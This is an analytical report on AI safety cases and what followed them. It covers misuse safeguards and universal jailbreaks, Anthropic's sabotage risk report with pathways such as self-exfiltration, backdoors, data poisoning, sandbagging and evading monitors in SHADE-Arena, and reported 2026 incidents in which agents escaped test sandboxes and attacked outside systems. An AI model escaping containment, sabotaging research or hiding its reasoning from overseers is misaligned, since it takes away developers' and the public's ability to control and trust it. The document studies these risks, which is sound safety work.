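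A model that completes the range might still be unable to break into a real company, because a simulated network may be easier to attack, for instance if it has no staff who would notice an intruder. A developer could reasonably make this argument, but it would then be relying on other people's defences, which it doesn't control and the template doesn't assess.

The result also undermines the template's scale of human skill, because once an agent can carry out the whole attack, it matters much less whether its user is a beginner or an apprentice. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues mainly asked whether AI would raise a person from one skill level to the next, and they described threats from AI acting autonomously as speculative. They still included tests of AI agents, because an attacker with some technical skill could build one.

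AISI has since found problems with the tests. In mid-2026 it reported that the usual limits on computing power affected the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. A model that fails within a tight budget may simply have run out of time, which is a failure of elicitation. In July the institute also reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating may raise a model's score, which is the safer kind of error for an inability argument, but it still suggests that the tasks don't measure what their designers intended.

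### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

When a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, it has to rely on safeguards. A red team might report that it took 40 hours to get a dangerous answer out of a protected model, but no one can judge from that figure alone whether the model is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues designed their misuse safety case to answer that question.

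Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to some disaster. Paid testers, who own no shares in the company, then try to get the protected model to answer these requests. They can look for known tricks online or buy them, as criminals could. The developer records how much time each tester spent and how useful the answers were, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's answer).

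Constant bans would interrupt the search, so instead of banning testers, the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real user would need to get a new account. A second red team measures that time.

The next step is to calculate what the delay does to the risk. The expected harm in a year is:

a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how long people keep trying, and safeguards lower that chance by using up their time. If a novice with an unprotected model would need t weeks to get through a certain number of requests, the same progress with safeguards takes t weeks plus the time spent on evasion.

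In the following invented example, novices spend as much time evading safeguards as on useful work, so in 12 months they get only as far as they would in 6 months with an unprotected model.

| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
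| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.14% | 0.95% | 0.37% |

With 100 attempts a year, the unprotected model adds 0.81 successful attacks to the 0.14 that would have happened anyway, while the protected model adds 0.23. The developer multiplies the number of added attacks by the damage per attack and compares the result with its threshold.

The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how patient criminals are. If 20% of the novices keep going for a year and 30% for three months, the protected model adds 0.36 attacks instead of 0.23, even though the safeguards are unchanged. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is a toy model with very uncertain inputs and some false assumptions. They want developers to choose cautious values, but worry that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

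Another concern in the paper is universal jailbreaks, simple tricks that make a protected model answer almost anything. Once somebody publishes one, evading the safeguards takes no time. In one simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after publication, because novices still need time to carry out an attack. A developer that promises to fix such problems within a month would therefore be fast enough. But the simulation assumes that no more people attempt misuse once the jailbreak is public, which seems optimistic if it is widely shared online. The approach also doesn't work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, a problem the paper leaves open.

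In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. Safeguards on a company's own service also don't apply to models that anyone can download. In July, the institute found that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. A misuse safety case for a closed model may therefore give society less time than it seems to.

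The misuse case even depends on part of the scheming argument, because it assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in real use. It dismisses the danger of faked good behaviour partly because language models didn't seem able to keep it up throughout safety testing. Evidence that models recognise tests makes this assumption harder to defend, although it is still unclear why a scheming model would want to help amateur criminals.

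### Which tests changed

Google DeepMind's stealth and awareness tests are the strongest candidate for evaluations with a new purpose. The company had published tests of dangerous abilities in 2024, including some on how well a model could reason about itself. In 2025 it used new results as evidence for a "scheming inability" argument, the name Balesni and colleagues had given their first argument. David Lindner worked on both the 2025 paper and the paper by Balesni and colleagues.

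Google DeepMind also had its own reason to write the tests, because its safety framework, updated in February 2025, sets thresholds for the same two abilities. The case for the label "rescoped" is therefore narrow, and depends more on the form of the argument than on the choice of abilities.

The study by Apollo Research and OpenAI also shares authors with the scheming sketch, including Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. But Apollo researchers were already publishing experiments on deception by AI systems, and the study tests whether training reduces covert action, not whether a safety case would hold. Researchers had also been studying unfaithful written reasoning since at least 2023, and new models that reason at length before they answer gave them a reason to study it in 2025. The July paper's link to the sketch is the hardest to judge, since two of the sketch's authors led the paper and adopted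 a test close to the one their sketch needed.

Google DeepMind used steps clearly similar to the template's to build its second set of cyber attack tests. It started with real attacks, worked out which skills they required and chose 48 challenges to measure those skills. But it credits a different framework, from 2025. AISI wrote the template with the Centre for the Governance of AI, yet its summaries of the range tests don't mention the template. The institute was already testing models for cyber abilities in May 2024, six months before the template came out. Researchers who write about safety cases have taken more notice of it, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses cyber inability templates as an example of existing practice.

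The misuse case was at least partly a response to tests already in progress. Three of its six authors worked at AISI, and it follows the five steps in the principles for evaluating safeguards that AISI had published in February 2025. AISI announced the case on 29 May under the title "Making safeguard evaluations actionable". AISI's summary of Boundary Point Jailbreaking doesn't mention a safety case.

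Google DeepMind wrote an internal misuse case for Deep Think in August 2025, when it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It asked experts how much the model would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save them. Clymer and colleagues' approach requires very similar estimates. But Google DeepMind had already described safety cases based on safeguards in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a month before the Clymer paper, and it cites its own earlier work for the principles.

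The randomised biology trial published in February 2026 gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices, some of whom had access to AI while the others had only the internet. It found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed all the tasks. The uplift calculation needs this kind of evidence for its success rates, which Clymer and colleagues leave to expert judgement. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and laboratory work with 153 people takes months to organise, so the researchers had probably settled their design before the misuse case came out. A citation of the case in their paper would show only that they had read it by the time they wrote up their results.

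| Evaluation | Already in progress? | Change made to fit an argument | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's stealth and awareness tests, 2025 | Partly | Results became evidence for a scheming inability claim | Rescoped |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI's anti-scheming study, September 2025 | Yes | None known | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Sabotage tests of Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 | Not established | None known | Unlinked (provisional) |
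| Monitoring of written reasoning, 2025 | Yes | A weaker test than faithfulness, with several possible causes | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Google DeepMind's cyber skills tests, 2025 | Yes | Same steps as the template, credited to another framework | Unlinked |
| AISI's cyber ranges, 2026 | Yes | None stated | Unlinked |
| AISI's jailbreaking research, February 2026 | Yes | None stated | Unlinked (provisional) |
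| Randomised biology trial, February 2026 | Probably | None known | Unlinked (provisional) |

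## Safety reports on deployed models and the effect of incidents

In 2025 Anthropic applied an argument like those in the sketches to a model already in use, and had to rely on whatever evidence was available. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks. Incidents are therefore the main alternative to the gaps named in the sketches as an explanation for the safety work of late 2026, although they can't explain anything published before they happened.

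### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, which it had released that May. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' wishes, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover misuse by people or milder faults such as flattery. Its conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, two newer models that were already out by then.

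*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes its argument about the sabotage risk from Opus 4 as practice for obligations that might come later. Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold of AI research ability at which Anthropic expected to need this kind of argument, and no decision depended on the conclusion.

Anthropic examined nine pathways to harm. Four concern its own research: the model could do safety work badly in general, sabotage particular safety projects, hide backdoors in code to help future models, or poison the data that will train those models. In three more, the model could leak secrets to damage Anthropic, copy itself out of the company, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside it. In the last two, it could sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Most of these are early steps that could lead to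 a catastrophe.

Three general claims support the argument on all nine:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it may misbehave in rare cases.

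Part of the evidence for claim 2 came from three tests. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to finish an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned at length first, it could not keep from mentioning the side task. In the second test, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose, and its work was generally either obvious sabotage or genuinely adequate. In the third, it had to commit sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely badly under the conditions most like real use, and somewhat better when it could easily tell which cases were being monitored. Anthropic was not confident that it had brought out the model's full ability on any of these tests.

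These claims are more reassuring about long, secret plans than about single harmful acts. Anthropic therefore assessed each pathway separately, recording how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's monitoring and factors specific to that pathway. Anthropic was least able to rule out deliberate leaks, which were also the furthest from a catastrophe.

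Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible", but its staff did not understand the risk pathways well enough to agree on a probability. In the sketches, Balesni and colleagues could calculate a 0.75% chance that an attempted attack succeeds because they had invented the inputs. Without a probability for Opus 4, nobody can compare its risk with a threshold like the one-in-ten-million chance in Buhl and colleagues' illustration.

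### METR's objections

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw an unredacted copy of the report, interviewed staff and asked for further evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It accepted claim 1 and Anthropic's verdict on every pathway, and "mostly" agreed with claims 2 and 3.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about reasoning the model might never write down. A model may need many written steps to sabotage an experiment, but hardly any to hide a bad goal or notice that it is being tested. METR called such unwritten reasoning "instinctual" and thought Opus 4 could be doing a significant amount of it undetected by Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic had admitted that its training probably discouraged the model from putting harmful information in its written reasoning, which made the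 problem harder to dismiss. This is an example of the gap on faithful reasoning (gap 5) in a real model. METR still thought hidden reasoning of this kind unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR also rejected some of the supporting arguments. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then give it less to do. METR replied that a model might pretend to be weak to avoid attention, or to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving, while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also saw almost no connection between being vulnerable to jailbreaks and being unreliable on complex tasks.

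METR wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what could overturn the conclusion. The diagrams in AISI's sketches are meant to show this, so Anthropic could have improved its report by using the same format.

The review led to changes. An earlier version contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR also recommended further tests, better filtering of training data and better tracking of incidents, about nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

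### What the sketches had missed

Samuel Bowman, who led the work, explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) how the original plan failed. His team had meant to defend three largely independent claims: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. These correspond to inability, trustworthiness and control in Clymer and colleagues' 2024 classification.

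None of the three was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do a fair amount of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out that something in a conversation might push a model out of its normal character and give it an opportunity to do damage. He also thought no leading company had all the infrastructure that control would need. His team ended up with a few dozen small claims, which it combined differently for each pathway.

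The work took about six months, most of it spent gathering information. The team asked hundreds of people to say who would see a given kind of odd behaviour, whom they would tell, whether anyone would get paged and how fast that person would respond. It found that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking affected two or three of the pathways, and that an interpretability method it had not prioritised could make part of the argument much stronger.

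Bowman said Anthropic had been working on misalignment safety cases for more than two years and had prepared a couple in detail for hypothetical models. Working on a real one changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". Even so, many of the difficulties were familiar:

| Difficulty | In the 2024 sketches | On Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reasoning | Gap 5 | Training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information |
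| Full elicitation | Gap 12 | Anthropic thought better prompting might noticeably improve the model's sabotage |
| Complete coverage of risks | Gap 11 | The team kept revising its list of pathways until it felt reasonably confident |
| Private logs | Gap 4 | Trade-offs between privacy, infrastructure and response time were still rough |
| Procedures for review | Gap 13 | It took several attempts to settle what METR should see and ask for |
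| Who responds to an alarm | Not named | Finding out took up much of the project |
| File permissions | Not named | An untracked problem weakened the argument on several pathways |

The sketches covered later scientific problems fairly well but largely omitted the practical ones, which depend on how a particular company works. AISI had noted in 2024, however, that a full case would need arguments about people and organisations.

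This comparison can't test the harder gaps. Anthropic's 2024 sketches assume that the developer can no longer rule out that its model could sandbag or undermine monitoring. For Opus 4, Anthropic still relied heavily on the model's inability to do such things well, and none of its three general claims needed a method such as debate.

### Risk reports in 2026

Anthropic made these reports a regular requirement in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the model, while the report on Opus 4 had come out five months after that model.

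Anthropic also changed the order of its argument between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. For Opus 4, it began with the model's weak abilities and ended with its goals. The first claim in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to develop coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic then presents its alignment assessment and argues that the model could not have undermined it. The model's inability now mainly supports the argument that it is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues predicted a shift of this kind in 2024, but it would have been necessary as models improved, regardless of the prediction.

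Anthropic also counts the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models among its reasons for confidence. In the 2024 sketches, the shortage of such realistic model organisms was a gap. The difficulty can be both, because a model that is hard to create on purpose may be less likely to arise by accident in ordinary training, but researchers also have fewer models for testing their detection methods.

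Anthropic published a broader risk report in early 2026, with eight sabotage pathways instead of nine and a separate chapter on the dangers of automated research. It also assessed a model for government use and a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests.

The policy itself names several research goals. For the point at which AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, lists plans to:

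- carry out "moonshot R&D for security", meaning unconventional projects to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats
- use interpretability in alignment assessments, and use red teams to test its auditing methods
- make its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined

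Testing auditing methods with a red team is the goal closest to a named gap (gap 3, on win conditions). But Anthropic had been running auditing games since March 2025, so this testing mostly continues existing work.

Anthropic can also change its plans. The policy requires a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes the goals in it as public targets that it will grade itself against. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

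Google DeepMind does not appear to have published an equivalent to Anthropic's report. Its closest document is the 2025 inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does not examine a range of pathways and the safeguards on each. Bowman called Anthropic's report the first from a leading AI company that he would reasonably describe as a safety case for this kind of misalignment. Google DeepMind's case was already public by then, so his claim holds only if a single inability argument doesn't count. He has some reason to exclude it, since he thinks this argument is becoming dubious for simple forms of sabotage.

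### OpenAI's guidelines for training

After the incidents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The company argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

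According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to check that their training data and graders don't reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further training. It also wants them to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, because the model might otherwise learn to disguise it. OpenAI says developers should let partly trained models attack their sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) and log agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit.

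IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's other guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. Those in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time.

These guidelines cover the organisational problems that took up so much of Bowman's time. But they are mostly good practices, and a company could follow all of them without showing that a particular run is safe. They also don't cover internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard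 stops it.

OpenAI introduces safety cases as a tool from "other safety-critical industries" and does not credit an AI safety case sketch. Its rule about graders can also be explained without one, since its own March 2025 study of cheating on coding tasks supported the same approach.

### Responses to the incidents

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons: the incident, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability.

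The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

On 20 September a model in training got around the new restrictions and reached the internet through a fault in the network's address system. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

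Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside systems during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It separately delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says Anthropic described the delay as unrelated to any incident.

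| Response | Speed | Size | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first restrictions, July 2026 | Immediate | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Within about five weeks | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Within days | 11 days for its most capable models | A model reached the internet |
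| Anthropic's transfer of staff, 2026 | Within weeks | About 150 engineers | Security, reliability and privacy |
| Alignment Project, after the debate sketch | Under three months to open, nine to announce grants | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment research, including gaps in the sketch |

Incidents clearly moved resources faster. Whether they also moved more is harder to judge, because nobody has published what the pauses cost. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, 150 of them cost about $37 million in six months, close to the roughly $36 million for the whole Alignment Project. UK AISI would probably have funded alignment research even without the debate sketch. But some of the engineers were working on reliability and privacy, which may have little to do with misaligned AI.

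Much of the work, including stronger sandboxes, network isolation and security logs, also addressed none of the thirteen named gaps. The clearest overlap was in monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, and in gathering evidence of its alignment during training.

Incidents may explain OpenAI's guidelines and its new monitoring, but not most of the research that followed the sketches. The Alignment Team's agenda, the Alignment Project, the debate protocol and all the auditing exercises date from before July 2026.

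### Did the sketches supply the plans?

A defender of the sketches could say that they gave companies a plan and that the incidents made it urgent. OpenAI's recent history fits the second claim. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the July attack, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The warnings alone did not change the company's priorities. However, the account does not connect them to a safety case.

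Some of the plans predated the incidents. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 included an appendix on safeguards against a misaligned model, and Anthropic's plan to log and search all its critical development work was in the policy that took effect days before the attack. But OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 applied to models it had released, and to internal models only in some cases. Requiring a safety case for training itself was a considerable extension, and it came after the attack.

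Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who both worked on the scheming sketch, were at OpenAI in 2026. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a commenter who says they were central to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and to a push for shared standards on monitoring. OpenAI later dismissed them and a colleague, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, but they believe they were dismissed for advocating safety. Balesni and Korbak could easily have brought ideas from the sketches into the company's plans, but nothing public shows that either worked on the September guidelines.

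The closest match in content came in November, when OpenAI invited four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards, work that it described as "complementing our safety cases". One of them was Apollo Research, which had led the scheming sketch. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will test:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
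- Demanding tests and red teams do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first two claims closely resemble supporting arguments in the 2024 sketch, and the last resembles its case for monitoring written reasoning. Still, the same organisation might well have arrived at these claims again without drawing on the sketch, since they address natural questions about scheming. The assessment also had a more immediate cause. In September, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

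Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have released a dated planning document that would settle whether it took a design from a safety case sketch after an incident. In its August post, OpenAI describes the new monitoring in detail without mentioning a sketch, and says that monitoring had long been part of its work.

By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was using safety cases in its own development process. Seven weeks earlier, it had called them an aspiration. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability.

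| Follow-up | Connection to a sketch | Main cause or change | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Bowman describes earlier cases for hypothetical models | Company policy; working on a real model changed the method | Relabelled |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reports, early 2026 | None known | Builds on the pilot | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Research goals in Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Similar to the red-team game | Mostly continues existing work | Unlinked (provisional) |
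| OpenAI's expanded monitoring, August 2026 | None stated | The July attack and Astra's abilities | Unlinked |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Two authors of a sketch on its staff | The incidents | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, November 2026 | Same organisation and similar claims | Public pledges to admit outside evaluators | Unlinked (provisional) |

The pilot report does not fit its grade well, because much more than its justification changed. But the changes were a response to Opus 4, and the original three-part plan had to be dropped. Anthropic had also promised "affirmative cases" before it published its sketches. Apollo's grade is the most likely to rise, because Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI and could explain in them where its four claims came from.

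## Named gaps with little or no traceable follow-up

Some of the gaps named in the sketches have received little attention since, or the work on them is hard to find. The agendas, grants, experiments, audits and company reports in the earlier sections are a fair sample of work in this field, but they don't cover all the literature on interpretability, privacy or regulation, so somebody may have worked on a gap that none of them addresses.

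### Three gaps from Anthropic's sketches

The gap most likely to have been neglected is an assumption in Anthropic's third sketch. A language model first learns to predict text, so it can imitate many characters, some of them deceptive. Further training then rewards the answers that people prefer. Anthropic worried that this second stage might make the deceptive characters more common, and described an experiment to test this. The developer gives the model a private scratchpad, hidden from the reward system, and adjusts the model until it reasons deceptively in 10% to 90% of cases. The result is reassuring if deceptive answers earn less reward on average, no particular kind of deception earns more, and deception becomes rarer as training continues.

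None of this helps if the model was already deceptive before the second stage, because it could spoil the experiment by exploration hacking. The sketch assumes that the developer has already made a convincing case against such deception, at least for the prompts used when the model grades or monitors other AI systems. Anthropic also noted that a model might deceive 1% of the time before the second stage and continue at the same rate. That could be acceptable in a grader, because it would change test results by at most 1%. It would be much worse in a monitor if the 1% included the attacks.

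No study in the earlier sections tries to supply the missing argument. The closest is Anthropic's claim, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, that its current training methods are unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals, but that claim is about a finished model.

Research has only partly addressed the problem of missing features. Anthropic's validation plan requires two numbers, the training examples needed to plant a backdoor and the repetitions needed to learn a feature. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. None of the studies in the earlier sections measures the second number. A random fifth of the training data would contain about 50 of the 250 documents, so if the second number is 50, which is a guess, the developer would have to run its method on somewhat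 more than a fifth of the data to be safe. If the second number is above 250, a single pass through all the data would not be enough.

The third candidate, reviewing private logs, probably doesn't belong on this list. In December 2024, a month after the sketches, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which an AI model summarises and groups conversations so that staff can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. Anthropic had presumably started building it before publishing the sketches. Clio could help show what kinds of conversation set off an alarm, but somebody still has to read a session to find out why a model's "harmful plan" feature was active in it. Anthropic suggested that developers might accept this limit for outside users, since the threats in question mostly arise when a company uses the model internally.

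### Updating, review and regulation

In their October 2024 overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Buhl and colleagues named several organisational gaps: when a safety case needs updating, who reviews it and what a regulator should do with it.

They suggested updating the safety case regularly, and also after events such as a new jailbreak. They also recommended that the developer keep measuring whatever the case relies on. For example, if the case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share after release. They left the details to later research.

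Several proposals followed. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which a developer would revise as its system changed. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) recommended that a company revise its general safety policy and its safety cases in response to each other, and noted that no frontier company had yet published a safety case. Clymer and colleagues described their misuse case as part of a continuing process. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* contains the most specific of the later proposals, a pattern for systems that change often. The developer compares each new version with the last, sets alert thresholds for measures of safety, and gives every piece of evidence a timestamp and a link to earlier versions.

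It is unclear whether any developer has put these proposals into practice. Anthropic's regular risk reports come closest, but periodic reports are slower than a safety case that changes with the system. Google DeepMind uses a buffer. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says the safety case itself should state what behaviour would invalidate it.

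There has been more progress on review. METR assessed Anthropic's pilot report with help from the company, while the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case worked almost entirely from published material. Six of them each spent about a day a week for three months, or four person-months, on a single round of comments. The same team working full time might have finished in three weeks. They also say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early on and asked for the missing analysis of hazards, instead of writing their own.

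A company rushing to release a model may not want to wait even three weeks. Buhl and colleagues thought developers should at least give the writing, reviewing and stress-testing of a safety case to different parts of the organisation. They warned that the most independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have the least time and technical experience.

They wanted a regulator that could store confidential cases securely, demand information, hear appeals and pay enough to attract experts. Staffing may be the hardest part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) cite a workshop at which British regulators described trouble recruiting people with a background in AI. They also cite a figure of under 1% for the share of new American AI PhDs who go into government. Regulators would take on this role through laws and guidance, so research papers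 can't settle whether they have since done so.

### Why the sketches contain so few probabilities

A safety case should ideally end with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic left this limit out of its sketches because confidence in each step would depend on experiments that nobody had done. Its control sketch concludes that a hostile model could not have more than an "X%" chance of doing serious damage unless more than "Y%" of its outputs were flagged, and leaves both numbers blank.

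Barrett and colleagues at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact examined what filling in such numbers would involve. They applied Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building and challenging safety arguments, to the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. They distinguished the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. For example, a developer might claim that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in a million, while a reader might be only 60% confident that the argument for this is right.

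They examined a small part of the template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This splits into three smaller claims: the developer detects the attack within one day, updates the safety case within the next five, and shuts the model down within one more. Each claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant. The argument also assumes that the three claims together are enough, so it has seven parts that could fail.

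For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the seven parts probabilities between 60% and 90%, then combined them in two ways:

- **Multiplying them.** This treats the parts as independent and gives about 17%.
- **Adding up the doubts.** The doubts come to 150%, so confidence can't be guaranteed to be above zero.

Both figures could be wrong. Detection and shutdown might depend on the same team and budget, so the parts could easily succeed or fail together. If the doubts overlapped completely, overall confidence would equal confidence in the weakest part, 60%. The seven guesses are therefore compatible with an overall confidence anywhere from 0% to 60%.

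To reach 95% confidence in this one claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. A full safety case has many more parts. With 50 independent parts at 99.3% each, overall confidence would be about 70%, and reaching 95% would require about 99.9% in each. That much confidence seems hard to justify for a claim such as that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

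The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness, because each extra uncertain claim lowers the total. A developer could improve its score by leaving out awkward steps. Assurance 2.0 lets people raise the numbers by hand to compensate, but that brings back the subjectivity the numbers were meant to reduce. Barrett and colleagues suggest that arguments with several independent routes to the same claim might do better, but leave this for future work.

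Barrett and colleagues also needed a source for the probabilities. They had no expert panel available, so they simulated one with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. Each copy made an estimate, received a summary of the others' answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. They then asked the panel about eight doubts in the hacking template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, including 67% for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning.

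These answers barely changed when the team repeated the exercise, so they are reproducible, but they may not be accurate because fifty copies of one small model will share many of the same mistakes. The forecasting test also provides only weak support, because questions about whether an AI company would follow its own emergency plan rarely have known answers to check against. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with AI help.

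They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby, the engineers behind Assurance 2.0, that such numbers are mainly useful for comparing options, for example to decide which doubt to investigate first. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) has since presented a new method of calculating confidence from the way an argument breaks down its claims. A better formula would help combine the inputs, but someone would still have to supply them.

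The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case, also led by Stephen Barrett, didn't publish a confidence figure because they found too many unresolved problems in the argument for a number to mean much. Two of them had tried to score how strongly each test result supported the conclusion. The exercise helped them think about the evidence, but they didn't find the scores themselves useful.

### Did the sketches name the wrong gaps?

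In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers justify safety cases largely by pointing to their record in dangerous industries. That record doesn't support safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use.

In those industries, safety work begins before anyone builds the system. Engineers list the hazards, remove the ones they can, and make the others less likely or less harmful. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept what remains. The safety case documents all of this. The AI sketches mostly start later, with a finished model, although Buhl and colleagues described safety cases as living documents in 2024. Feakins and colleagues contrast the sketches with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it passed flight tests.

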